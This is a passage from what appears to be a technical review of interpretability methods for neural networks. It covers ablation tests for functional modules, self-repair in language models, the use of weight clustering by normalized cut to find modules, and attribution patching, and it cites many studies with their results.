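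The method's deeper assumption is that a trained network has separate mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and admit that one may doubt whether networks beyond toy models have true mechanisms at all. They argue that the method imposes less on the network than a transcoder does, because any combination of components is a set of weights that the original architecture could have. The stable number of subcomponents supports them to some extent, since a method that produced parts the network doesn't have would probably produce more of them when it had room for more.

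But rank and frequency are only stand-ins for simplicity, and the papers on these methods say no general measure of it exists. Rank also depends on how a network is divided into layers. As *Interpretability in Parameter Space* notes, the same computation can look simple in one layer and complicated when spread over several, so these methods may be biased toward mechanisms that follow the architecture, even when the network's own mechanisms do not.

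## Testing whether a group of units or weights is a functional module

Masks, clustering and parameter decomposition produce candidate modules. To check whether a candidate performs the computation attributed to it, an analyst ablates parts of the network and measures accuracy on the target function and on other tasks.

### Four tests

Suppose a network adds and multiplies, and a search has returned a group of weights for addition. The tests would run in this order:

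1. **Sufficiency.** Keep the group, ablate everything else and measure addition. Success shows that the group can add by itself. It doesn't show that the intact network adds this way, since masks can find working subnetworks even in random weights.
2. **Necessity.** Restore the rest, ablate the group and measure addition again. Failure shows that the network depends on the group for addition, though the group might only deliver the inputs.
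3. **Exclusivity.** With the group still ablated, measure multiplication. If it survives, the damage is specific to addition, at least among the tasks tested.
4. **Double dissociation.** Ablate a second group, found for multiplication, and look for the opposite damage. Multiplication might have survived the loss of the first group only because it tolerates damage better than addition does. A difference in tolerance can't explain why the second group's removal spares addition and destroys multiplication.

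The table gives invented results for three candidates in a network that normally gets 98% on both tasks and would get 1% by guessing.

| Candidate | Intervention | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| True addition module | keep only this | 97% | 1% |
| | remove this | 1% | 97% |
| Part every task needs | keep only this | 1% | 1% |
| | remove this | 1% | 1% |
| One of two spare adders | keep only this | 97% | 1% |
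| | remove this | 97% | 97% |

An analyst who removes each candidate and measures only addition can't distinguish the true module from the part every task needs, because removing either one harms addition. Using only the sufficiency test would leave the analyst unable to distinguish the module from the spare adder, since both can add.

The sufficiency test has to keep exactly what the analyst claims is in the module. Circuit studies often keep all the outgoing connections of the chosen components, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that keeping all of them raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections.

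Real results are rarely as clear as those in the table. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares circuits for five tasks that test knowledge of linguistic rules with circuits for five that test the use of language. Circuits for each kind of task did better on other tasks of that kind than on tasks of the other kind. This fits the crossed pattern of a double dissociation, but the difference is only one of degree.

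### What to put in place of a removed activation

Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with another value. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a set of inputs, and resampling ablation uses its activation on a different input.

Suppose a unit outputs 9 for a singular subject and 11 for a plural one. The next layer subtracts 10, then chooses "is" if the result is negative and "are" if it is positive. Zero ablation makes the result −10 on every sentence, which is ten times the usual signal for "is". This inserts a strong false signal instead of removing information, a risk that *Circuit Breaking* (2023) describes. Mean ablation works here because it gives 10 − 10 = 0, which favours neither verb.

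But a unit's average output can itself be meaningful. If another unit outputs 0 for past tense, 5 for present and 10 for future, mean ablation may make the network process every sentence as present tense. Performance on present-tense sentences would then show no damage, although the unit matters for them too.

Resampling always uses a value that the unit actually produces, but single draws are noisy. In the singular and plural example, about half the draws leave the answer unchanged and the other half push it firmly to the wrong verb. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) took replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between them. The replacement value may also be inconsistent with the rest of the network's activations, which still come from the original input.

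The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, for their effect on ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero changed almost nothing. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced this preference on new questions. Yet replacing their activations with their averages, or with values from other questions, had almost no effect. This is because the activations were nearly the same on every question. They typically deviated from their averages by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model relies on this nearly constant signal, but there is no evidence that the signal carries information about any particular capital.

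Removing a weight raises the same problem. If a weight of 2 carries a signal that is always close to 5, setting the weight to zero lowers the receiving unit's input by about 10 every time. The resulting damage may show only that the unit depends on this constant offset.

Sufficiency scores also depend on the choice of replacement, because the analyst has to replace everything outside the group. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that a well-known GPT-2 circuit reproduced the full model less well under resampling than under mean ablation. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), zero and mean ablation gave similar results for operations on two strings of text but not for operations on a single string.

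At a minimum, an analyst should repeat the main result with a second kind of ablation. Li and Subramani describe optimal ablation, which replaces the ablated activations with whichever constant harms the model least. Any damage that remains can't come from a poor choice of constant.

### Comparing with random groups

A random comparison group needs the same number of parts as the candidate, of the same type and from the same layers, because the network depends on some parts more than others. An early layer, for example, feeds everything after it. If a candidate has eight neurons in layer 14 and four in layer 21, each random group should too.

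Comparing the candidate with one random group isn't enough, because that group may happen to include an important part. With 99 random groups, removing a candidate that is no different from them has only a 1% chance of doing more damage than removing any of them. The analyst also has to run this comparison on examples that weren't used to choose the candidate, since a search for important parts will find some that look important only by luck.

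An ablation's design can rule out other trivial explanations. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares intact models with models missing either selected or random parameters. It takes the selected parameters proportionally from all layers, so damage to one critical layer can't explain the result.

As the capital-city neurons show, a candidate can easily beat random groups without carrying any content specific to the task. Replacing the candidate's activations with values from other inputs of the same kind tests for such content. Li and Subramani's comparison with parts found for other tasks instead checks whether nearly every task needs the candidate.

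### Redundancy

Suppose two hidden units, h1 and h2, always have the same activation, and the output is the larger of the two. When both are 3, the output is 3. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 3, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. An analyst who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the output depends only on these two units. Each unit passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test, which only the pair passes.

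Finding such pairs requires removing parts in combination, and the number of combinations doubles with each added part. Twelve parts have 4,096 subsets, and 100 have more than 10³⁰.

An exhaustive search is therefore feasible only in small networks or among a few preselected parts. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports such a search in 30 recurrent networks that track whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. The test replaces a set of units' activations with those from another sequence and checks whether the output changes accordingly. All 30 networks were 100% accurate, but they differed in how many units carried the answer. The smallest set that passed at least 90% of the time had two units in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in 1.

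### Compensation in language models

McGrath and colleagues found a less exact kind of redundancy in a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays, and ablated its layers one at a time. They compared two measures of a layer's importance for the model's preferred next token. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to that token's score. The total effect is how much the score changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers recompute their outputs.

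For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the damage can spread. After the team ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

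*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the work to single attention heads, ordinary text and several families of models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such compensation for many heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect.

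Some of the compensation for a removed head occurs without backup from other components. Before producing its output, a transformer rescales the sum of its components' contributions to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the rescaling amplifies the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to roughly 30% of the compensation to this effect, though they consider the number imprecise. With zero ablation, removing a helpful head could even raise the correct token's score.

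Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts don't switch on in response to damage. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply removing these neurons' signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). The contribution of a later part r mostly followed a straight line:

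$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model, the part contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it opposes the verdict. With the signal removed, it contributes 1 and supports the verdict. A standard ablation compares only these two values, so the part appears to compensate for the missing signal, although it follows the same rule in both cases. Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those had a negative slope. These proportions may not hold for models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues preselected parts that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

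Their analysis also partly explains why different types of ablation give different results. Zero and mean ablation of the same neuron remove different amounts of the signal because they leave different values of λ, which also vary from prompt to prompt.

Parts of intact models also commonly oppose each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, many layers partly reverse the contribution of the layer just before them. GPT-2 was one of the exceptions, so this effect can't explain the compensation that Rushing and Nanda observed in GPT-2.

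However the network compensates for an ablated part, a small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the part is unimportant. Rushing and Nanda think most circuit searches will still find the main parts, because a few matter far more than the rest and compensation is rarely complete. They expect mistakes with borderline parts and on narrow tasks, where compensation may be complete. An analyst can reduce the problem by also measuring the part's direct effect, or by ablating it together with the parts that respond to its removal. Removing more parts can also trigger new responses. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten of a Pythia model's heads that retrieve earlier text, one after another, and found that the backup response grew during the removals.

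### The microprocessor objection

A part can pass the tests for necessity and exclusivity without having the function its name suggests. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, which engineers understand completely. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining transistors, about 385 of the simulated chip's 3,510, mattered for only one or two games.

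A transistor that stops only Donkey Kong when damaged and one that stops only Space Invaders form a double dissociation, but neither is specialized for a game. The chip's transistors form general-purpose parts, such as adders and registers, that any program can use. If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games that used a certain instruction, damage to the circuitry for that instruction would stop only Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording therefore call the result "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalize to other games.

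"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that removing transistors could have been more informative if the processor had repeated the same mathematical operation at every step. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate a single function like this in a brain, but someone who studies a network trained on arithmetic can test it on nothing but additions. Isolating a function is harder with language, where even choosing between "is" and "are" involves recognizing words, finding the subject and suppressing other continuations.

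Under the definition used here, a single transistor also fails the sufficiency test for a Donkey Kong module because it can't run the game by itself. The parts that could run the game would include most of the general-purpose machinery, and removing them would stop the other games too. Exclusivity always depends on which other tasks the analyst tried, so testing more tasks also helps. The supposed Donkey Kong transistor would no longer seem specific to that game if another tested game used the same instruction.

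These replies support claims about where a function resides, but Jonas and Kording's broader complaint is that knowing the location is only the beginning of understanding. They say that removing larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they wouldn't call this understanding. Answering them requires evidence about what a part computes. One way to get it is to predict the specific wrong answer the network will give when the part is altered, not just a loss of accuracy.

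Yavuz tried this with two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* where the model must identify the main character, Simba, to reach the answer, Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model is asked only for the main character. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three small language models, while changing random neurons never did. But part of the effect was general disruption, because activations from an unrelated two-step question also greatly weakened the preference for the right answer.

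### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even if an explanation passes every test, a different one might pass too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined this in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. The first example network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

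They first ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these 85, they then listed every way of labelling its units with logic gates that fitted the activations. For example, a unit that outputs a + b has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. If activations above 0.5 count as "true", the unit computes OR, but with a threshold of 1.5 it computes AND. Later units rule out some labels, but the 85 circuits still had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

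They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for units that might hold the intermediate results. To test a match, they replaced the units' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. The first method never found just one interpretation for a network, and the second found just one match for fewer than 2% of networks. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone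 contained 3,209 working circuits.

The circuit counts partly reflect a lenient test. Méloux and colleagues required each circuit to be sufficient but did not require it to be necessary, so a working circuit with an idle connection added could count as a second circuit. The matches with algorithms are harder to dismiss, because they passed a test that changes the network's internal activations, and the two algorithms are different ways of computing XOR.

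Méloux and colleagues consider accepting multiple explanations as long as each predicts what the network does and lets people control it. This may be enough for someone who wants to remove an ability, but it won't show which algorithm the network uses. They also consider requiring more of an explanation, for example that it account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and they recommend combining several kinds of evidence. In their experiments, preferring the simplest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one.

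They leave open whether the problem persists in large language models, but later work suggests it does. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained a mask on GPT-2's connections for the task of choosing the correct one of two names. They then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an intersection over union of 4.1%, against about 1.9% expected by chance. Each circuit was 100% accurate by itself, and removing either one left accuracy near 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

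When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, the model failed even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial or the many other remaining connections interfere with the second circuit. The training objective also rewarded both accuracy and failure when the circuit is removed, so the masks were trained to pass both tests. The results therefore show that more than one circuit can pass the tests, but they don't show that the intact model uses both circuits.

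Yavuz's 12-neuron groups could also be divided. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, either of two non-overlapping subsets could do so alone. By contrast, in the example with the larger of two units, the output changes only if both units are removed.

Different circuits can also each capture only part of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits differed, but connections found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy a token or recall a memorized one, depending on a cue. The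 tests detected the difference in the six transformers where ablation had shown that the two rules used different components.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. An analyst who finds two circuits for the same function therefore has to test each on the other's inputs before deciding whether they represent one mechanism or two.

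## How functional modules compare with clusters in the weights

Finding functional modules with masks or ablations requires running the network on many examples. Clustering the weights doesn't, so it would save a lot of work if the clusters matched the functional modules.

### Finding clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each unit is a node, and each weight is an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value. They look for a partition of the units into k clusters with a low normalized cut, or n-cut:

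$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

W is the total strength of the edges between cluster i and the rest of the network. The volume, vol, is the total strength of the edges at each unit, summed over the cluster's units, so edges inside the cluster count twice. Each term is therefore the share of a cluster's edge strength that leads out of it, and dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share.

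The toy network that adds a and b and subtracts d from c has eight edges, each with a strength of 1. Inputs a and c connect to h1, b and d connect to h2, and both hidden units connect to both outputs. Here are four ways to divide it:

| Partition | Edges between clusters | Volumes | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c, h1, s} and {b, d, h2, t} | 2 | 8 and 8 | 0.50 |
| {a, c, h1} and {b, d, h2, s, t} | 2 | 6 and 10 | 0.53 |
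| {a, b, h1, s} and {c, d, h2, t} | 4 | 8 and 8 | 1.00 |
| {a} and everything else | 1 | 1 and 15 | 1.07 |

Separating a from the other units breaks only one edge, but it is a's only edge, so the n-cut is high. No partition into two clusters has an n-cut below 0.50. The best partition groups a with c and b with d, which splits both the addition and the subtraction in half. The third partition keeps each computation's inputs with its output, but its n-cut is twice that of the best partition. The clusters don't match the two computations because both computations use the same hidden units, which only pass values along.

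Larger networks have too many partitions to check, so Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering:

1. Put the edge strengths in a table A, and put each unit's total edge strength on the diagonal of a table D.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every unit, and strongly connected units tend to get similar numbers.
3. Use each unit's k numbers as its coordinates, and group nearby units with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

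For two clusters in the toy network, the first eigenvector assigns every unit the same number. The second assigns 1 to a and c, 0.71 to h1, 0 to s and t, −0.71 to h2, and −1 to b and d. Since s and t have the same coordinates, k-means puts them in the same cluster, which gives an n-cut of 0.53 instead of 0.50. An earlier paper on the method, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), explains that spectral clustering solves only a relaxed version of the n-cut problem.

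A network may also have a low n-cut because of its mix of large and small weights, regardless of how they are arranged. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network and repeat this 50 times. If the original has a lower n-cut than the shuffled versions, its weights are arranged in an unusually clustered way. The toy network would fail this test. Its first layer has four weights of 1 and four of 0, which can be arranged in 70 ways. An n-cut of 0.50 is possible in 14 of these arrangements and a lower one in none, so one shuffle in five would match the original.

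### Grouping units by their connection patterns

Most methods for finding communities in a graph assume more edges within communities than between them. This assumption is a poor fit for layered networks, where units in the same layer have no edges between them even if they do the same job. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) instead groups units with similar patterns of connections to other layers.

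Their follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), tests this on data generated by three independent networks, each with two hidden layers and 15 units per layer. After they trained one network on all the data and deleted its small weights, the method recovered the three parts. This is an easy case because the three parts are unrelated. In the toy network, the method would make the same mistake as spectral clustering, because a and c have identical connections, and so do b and d.

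### How training changes the clusters

Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units on the MNIST digits. They then pruned them, gradually removing weights during further training until only 10% remained. With 12 clusters, untrained networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. The trained networks had the following averages, with five networks per row:

| Regularization | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
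|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | no | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | no | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | no | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| None | yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 | yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 | yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Training lowered the n-cut slightly, and pruning lowered it further except in the L1 networks. Dropout widened the gap between the trained networks and their shuffled versions, much as it raised Q in the networks of Lange and colleagues. The L1 networks show why the comparison with shuffled weights matters. Before pruning, their n-cut was the lowest of the four, but shuffling lowered it much further. This is probably because so few large weights remained that shuffling them broke the network into nearly separate pieces, while a working network must keep its inputs connected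 to its outputs.

Even the most clustered networks in the table are far from modular. An n-cut of 8.35 with 12 clusters means that, on average, 70% of a cluster's edge strength connects it to other clusters, compared with about 86% before training.

Convolutional networks gave weaker results. After pruning, none of the 40 small ones had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled versions. A larger type trained on CIFAR-10 usually did, but only with both dropout and pruning. Six well-known networks trained on ImageNet each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions, though sometimes the difference was very small (4.13 compared with 4.19 for one network).

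To find out whether the clusters come from learning, Filan and colleagues trained networks on random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images the networks learned nothing, and those trained without dropout had an average n-cut of 9.34 after pruning, almost the same as after shuffling (9.33). With 3,000 images the networks could memorize the labels, and all ten trained without dropout had lower n-cuts than every shuffled version (8.75 on average, compared with 9.15). Clusters therefore seem to form when a network learns something. But memorizing random labels has no obvious subtasks, so clusters aren't evidence that a network has divided its work into meaningful parts.

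Tasks with separable parts sometimes strengthened the clusters. In one experiment, each image showed two narrow digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. Its n-cut after pruning was 8.46, well below the 9.18 of its shuffled versions. The gap was much smaller (8.92 compared with 9.04) when both digits were always the same and the network only had to name that digit. But with pictures of clothing, the two versions of the task differed little. Mixing the digits with an unrelated task, counting vertical lines, did not lower the n-cut below that of networks trained only on lines.

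### Whether weight clusters do distinct jobs

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested what such clusters do in image classifiers. They split each cluster by layer and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They used two kinds of measure:

- **Importance** is the drop in accuracy when they remove the group.
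- **Coherence** is how far the group's units respond to, or serve, the same thing. One version takes the difference between the largest and smallest drop in accuracy across classes, which should be large if the group serves only a few of them. Another uses gradients to create an image that activates the whole group as strongly as possible, then records the total activation as a visualization score.

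They summarize the results in two ways. The Fisher statistic averages the negative logarithm of each group's percentile rank among the random groups. It is about 0.98 if the clusters are no different from random groups and would be 3.69 if each one ranked above all 19. The effect measure describes the typical cluster, with values above 1 meaning that it scores higher than the average random group. For clusters found in the weights of the whole network, the results were:

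| Network and data | Importance, Fisher | Importance, effect | Visualization, Fisher | Visualization, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | – | – |

An unusually large number of clusters matter more than random groups of units, but in three of the five networks the typical cluster matters less than a random group. It therefore makes more sense to examine the highest-ranking clusters than to pick clusters at random. The random groups match the clusters in size and layer but not in connection strength, so some clusters may rank highly because their weights are large, whether or not their units work together.

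The clusters didn't specialize in particular classes. Removing the typical cluster affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group, in every network and with every clustering method. The clusters may still specialize in other ways, such as detecting a texture that many classes share, and the visualization scores give some support for this possibility. Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups worth studying, since it doesn't identify what a group computes.

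They also clustered units by the correlations between their activations and found no clear overall advantage over clustering the weights. In the CIFAR-10 network, however, clusters based on activations had much higher visualization scores, with Fisher statistics of 2.34 and 2.67 compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for clusters based on the weights.

### Building the clusters in advance

Another approach is to build two clusters into the network and see whether training gives them different functions, as Béna and Goodman did in their experiment with pairs of handwritten digits. The two halves were recurrent modules of 25 units each, and the network had to name one of the two digits, chosen according to whether both were odd or even or one was each. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of the 625 possible connections in each direction that the network could use. For this design the modularity score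 of the weights is

$$Q=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

The modularity score Q reaches its maximum of 0.5 when nothing connects the modules. Specialization was measured by training a small extra network to read each digit from each module, by ablating a module, and by checking how a module's activity varied with each digit. All three measures showed only weak specialization even when Q was above 0.4, which most researchers would consider very modular, and rose sharply only near the maximum.

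This is less surprising given the number of connections. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to p = 1/9, or about 69 connections each way, which is enough to carry much more information than whether a digit is odd. Reducing these to one each way raises Q only to 0.498. Accuracy also rose as Béna and Goodman added connections, so the sparsely connected networks that specialized most were less accurate.

Specialization also depended on resources. The number of connections between modules mattered most when each module received only its own digit. When both modules received both digits, the number of units in each module mattered most, because modules specialized once they were too small to recognize both digits. Specialization disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, since a module that recognized one could usually infer the other.

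A module's function could change while the network was processing an input. With many connections, specialization collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. In another version, each digit appeared out of noise at a random time. Both modules began to specialize in the first digit while it was the only one visible. Once the second appeared, each module started to specialize in its own digit, but this specialization then faded. A label for a weight cluster may therefore stop being correct from one time step to the next, even though the weights stay the same.

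These networks are tiny and solve an artificial task. But the task was ideal for a division of labour, so moderately separate clusters probably don't guarantee specialization elsewhere. Béna and Goodman also examined only the two built-in modules, and they acknowledge that specialized groups could include units from both.

### Predicting which units are active together

In *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024) examined how well a network's weights predict clusters found from its activations. They trained recurrent networks to decide which of two noisy signals had the higher average, then grouped units whose activations rose and fell together. In one network, two of the four resulting modules tracked the evidence, one for each answer. Cutting either module's connections to the output reduced accuracy to nearly 0% when that module's answer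 was correct and had no effect otherwise.

This apparent double dissociation separates two answers rather than two computations. Guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy near 0% means the damaged network almost always chose the other answer. The modules may well have compared the signals together and differed only in which answer they supported.

In feedforward layers, the incoming weights largely determine which units are correlated. If the inputs are independent and equally variable, and each unit adds up its weighted inputs, the correlation between two units equals the cosine similarity of their incoming weights. For example, a unit with weights of (3, 4) has a correlation of 24/25, or 0.96, with a unit with weights of (4, 3), and 0 with a unit with weights of (4, −3). Tanner and colleagues sent random signals through two inputs to 100 units and found that the modules corresponded to the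 four combinations of positive and negative weights. These weights were random, so modules of correlated units can appear in an untrained network.

The sign-based rule became less accurate with more inputs. Ten inputs allow 1,024 combinations of signs, far more than there are units to group. Cosine similarity still predicted the correlations well.

The similarity of the weights between recurrent units did not predict the similarity of the units' activity, because that activity also depends on what the units were doing a moment earlier. Tanner and colleagues did better with the Jacobian, a table of how each unit's next activation responds to a small change in every other unit. Averaged over a trial, the similarity of its rows had a correlation of 0.40 with the similarity of the units' activity in the comparison task, and 0.27 in a simpler task. But the Jacobian depends on the current activations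 as well as the weights, so an analyst has to run the network to compute it. The similarity of the weights from the inputs to the recurrent units also correlated with the similarity of the recurrent units' activity, at 0.51 in one trained network.

These predictions use units with similar incoming weights, which are often not strongly connected to one another. Groups of such units are closer to the groups of Watanabe and colleagues than to the clusters of Filan and colleagues. The predictions are about what drives a unit rather than what it affects.

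Some studies, such as *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), calculate separate Q scores for the weights and the activity correlations of the same network. Both scores can be high even if the two partitions group the units differently. The adjusted Rand index, which *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) uses, compares the partitions directly. It is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

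### Training for modular weights

If clusters and functions don't coincide after ordinary training, one can try to bring them together by changing the training. Filan and colleagues tried a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues that spectral clustering uses, because low eigenvalues mean that a graph is easy to divide. They tested it on networks with three hidden layers of 64 units and small digit images:

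| Penalty | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut after shuffling | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

They conclude that the penalty makes networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. The figures only partly support this. Without pruning, accuracy didn't suffer, but shuffling the weights gave a lower n-cut, so the arrangement of the weights wasn't unusually clustered. With pruning, the arrangement was unusually clustered, but accuracy fell by almost four percentage points.

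Another method needs less computation and changes only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues randomly assigned each hidden unit one of ten tags, multiplied weights between units with different tags by 0.6 and multiplied those between units with the same tag by 4.6. They then trained the networks as usual. After pruning, the MNIST networks had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 after shuffling, and were as accurate as ordinary networks. The method had little effect on convolutional networks. It also fixes the clusters before training. Training may then give the clusters separate functions, but the n-cut doesn't measure this.

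*Growing Brains* (2023) gives the units of a recurrent network positions in space and penalizes long connections more than short ones. After training, units that were active in the same tasks were closer together than if their positions had been shuffled. This did not happen with an L1 penalty or no penalty, but those comparisons are weak evidence about modularity, because a unit's position affects training only when the penalty is larger for longer connections. The result with the distance-based penalty does show that a penalty on the weights can bring units with similar activity closer together.

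In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI forced most of a language model's weights to zero during training, without specifying any clusters. The circuits for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict text about equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired the model's performance on that circuit's task, so the circuits passed a necessity test as well as a sufficiency test.

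Comparing models with similar losses doesn't show how much sparsity reduces performance, since a model has less capacity when most of its weights are zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that these models keep only some of their ability to model language, but that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in dense models. This makes it easier to identify a module from the weights, but small circuits don't have to form clusters, because several can share the same units.

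To study an existing dense model, the OpenAI researchers train a sparse model alongside it. Linear maps translate between the two models' activations, and training requires the combined network to work with any mixture of dense and sparse layers. An analyst could then look for a circuit in the sparse model and test it in the dense one.

### When to use weight clusters

Weight clusters are most likely to have separate functions when very few connections cross between them and each receives its own inputs. Béna and Goodman's results suggest counting these crossing connections instead of relying on the modularity score Q, and comparing the count with how much information the clusters need to exchange. Clusters in networks trained in the usual way are rarely this separate, as most of a cluster's edge strength is in connections to neurons outside it.

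In such networks, clusters can still suggest which groups to ablate first if the network is more clustered than its shuffled versions. A lack of clusters is much weaker evidence about modules, because separate computations can share units. An analyst who suspects such sharing should train a mask on the weights for each computation, even if the clustering method finds no clusters.

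## How functional modules compare with attribution scores

Ablating every part of a large model separately takes too long. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out that a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion MLP neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, and testing each one takes another run of the model. An attribution score estimates the effect of an ablation from a gradient, so the analyst can score every part at once and keep the highest-scoring ones. Many of the circuits in recent papers come from such scores.

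### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

Suppose a unit has the activation a on the original input and a′ on a contrasting input. M is a measure of the output, such as the score for "are" minus the score for "is". Replacing the activation and running the rest of the model gives the exact effect, a procedure called activation patching:

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$$

Close to a, M is almost a straight line whose slope is its derivative. Attribution patching assumes that this line continues all the way to a′:

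$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a}$$

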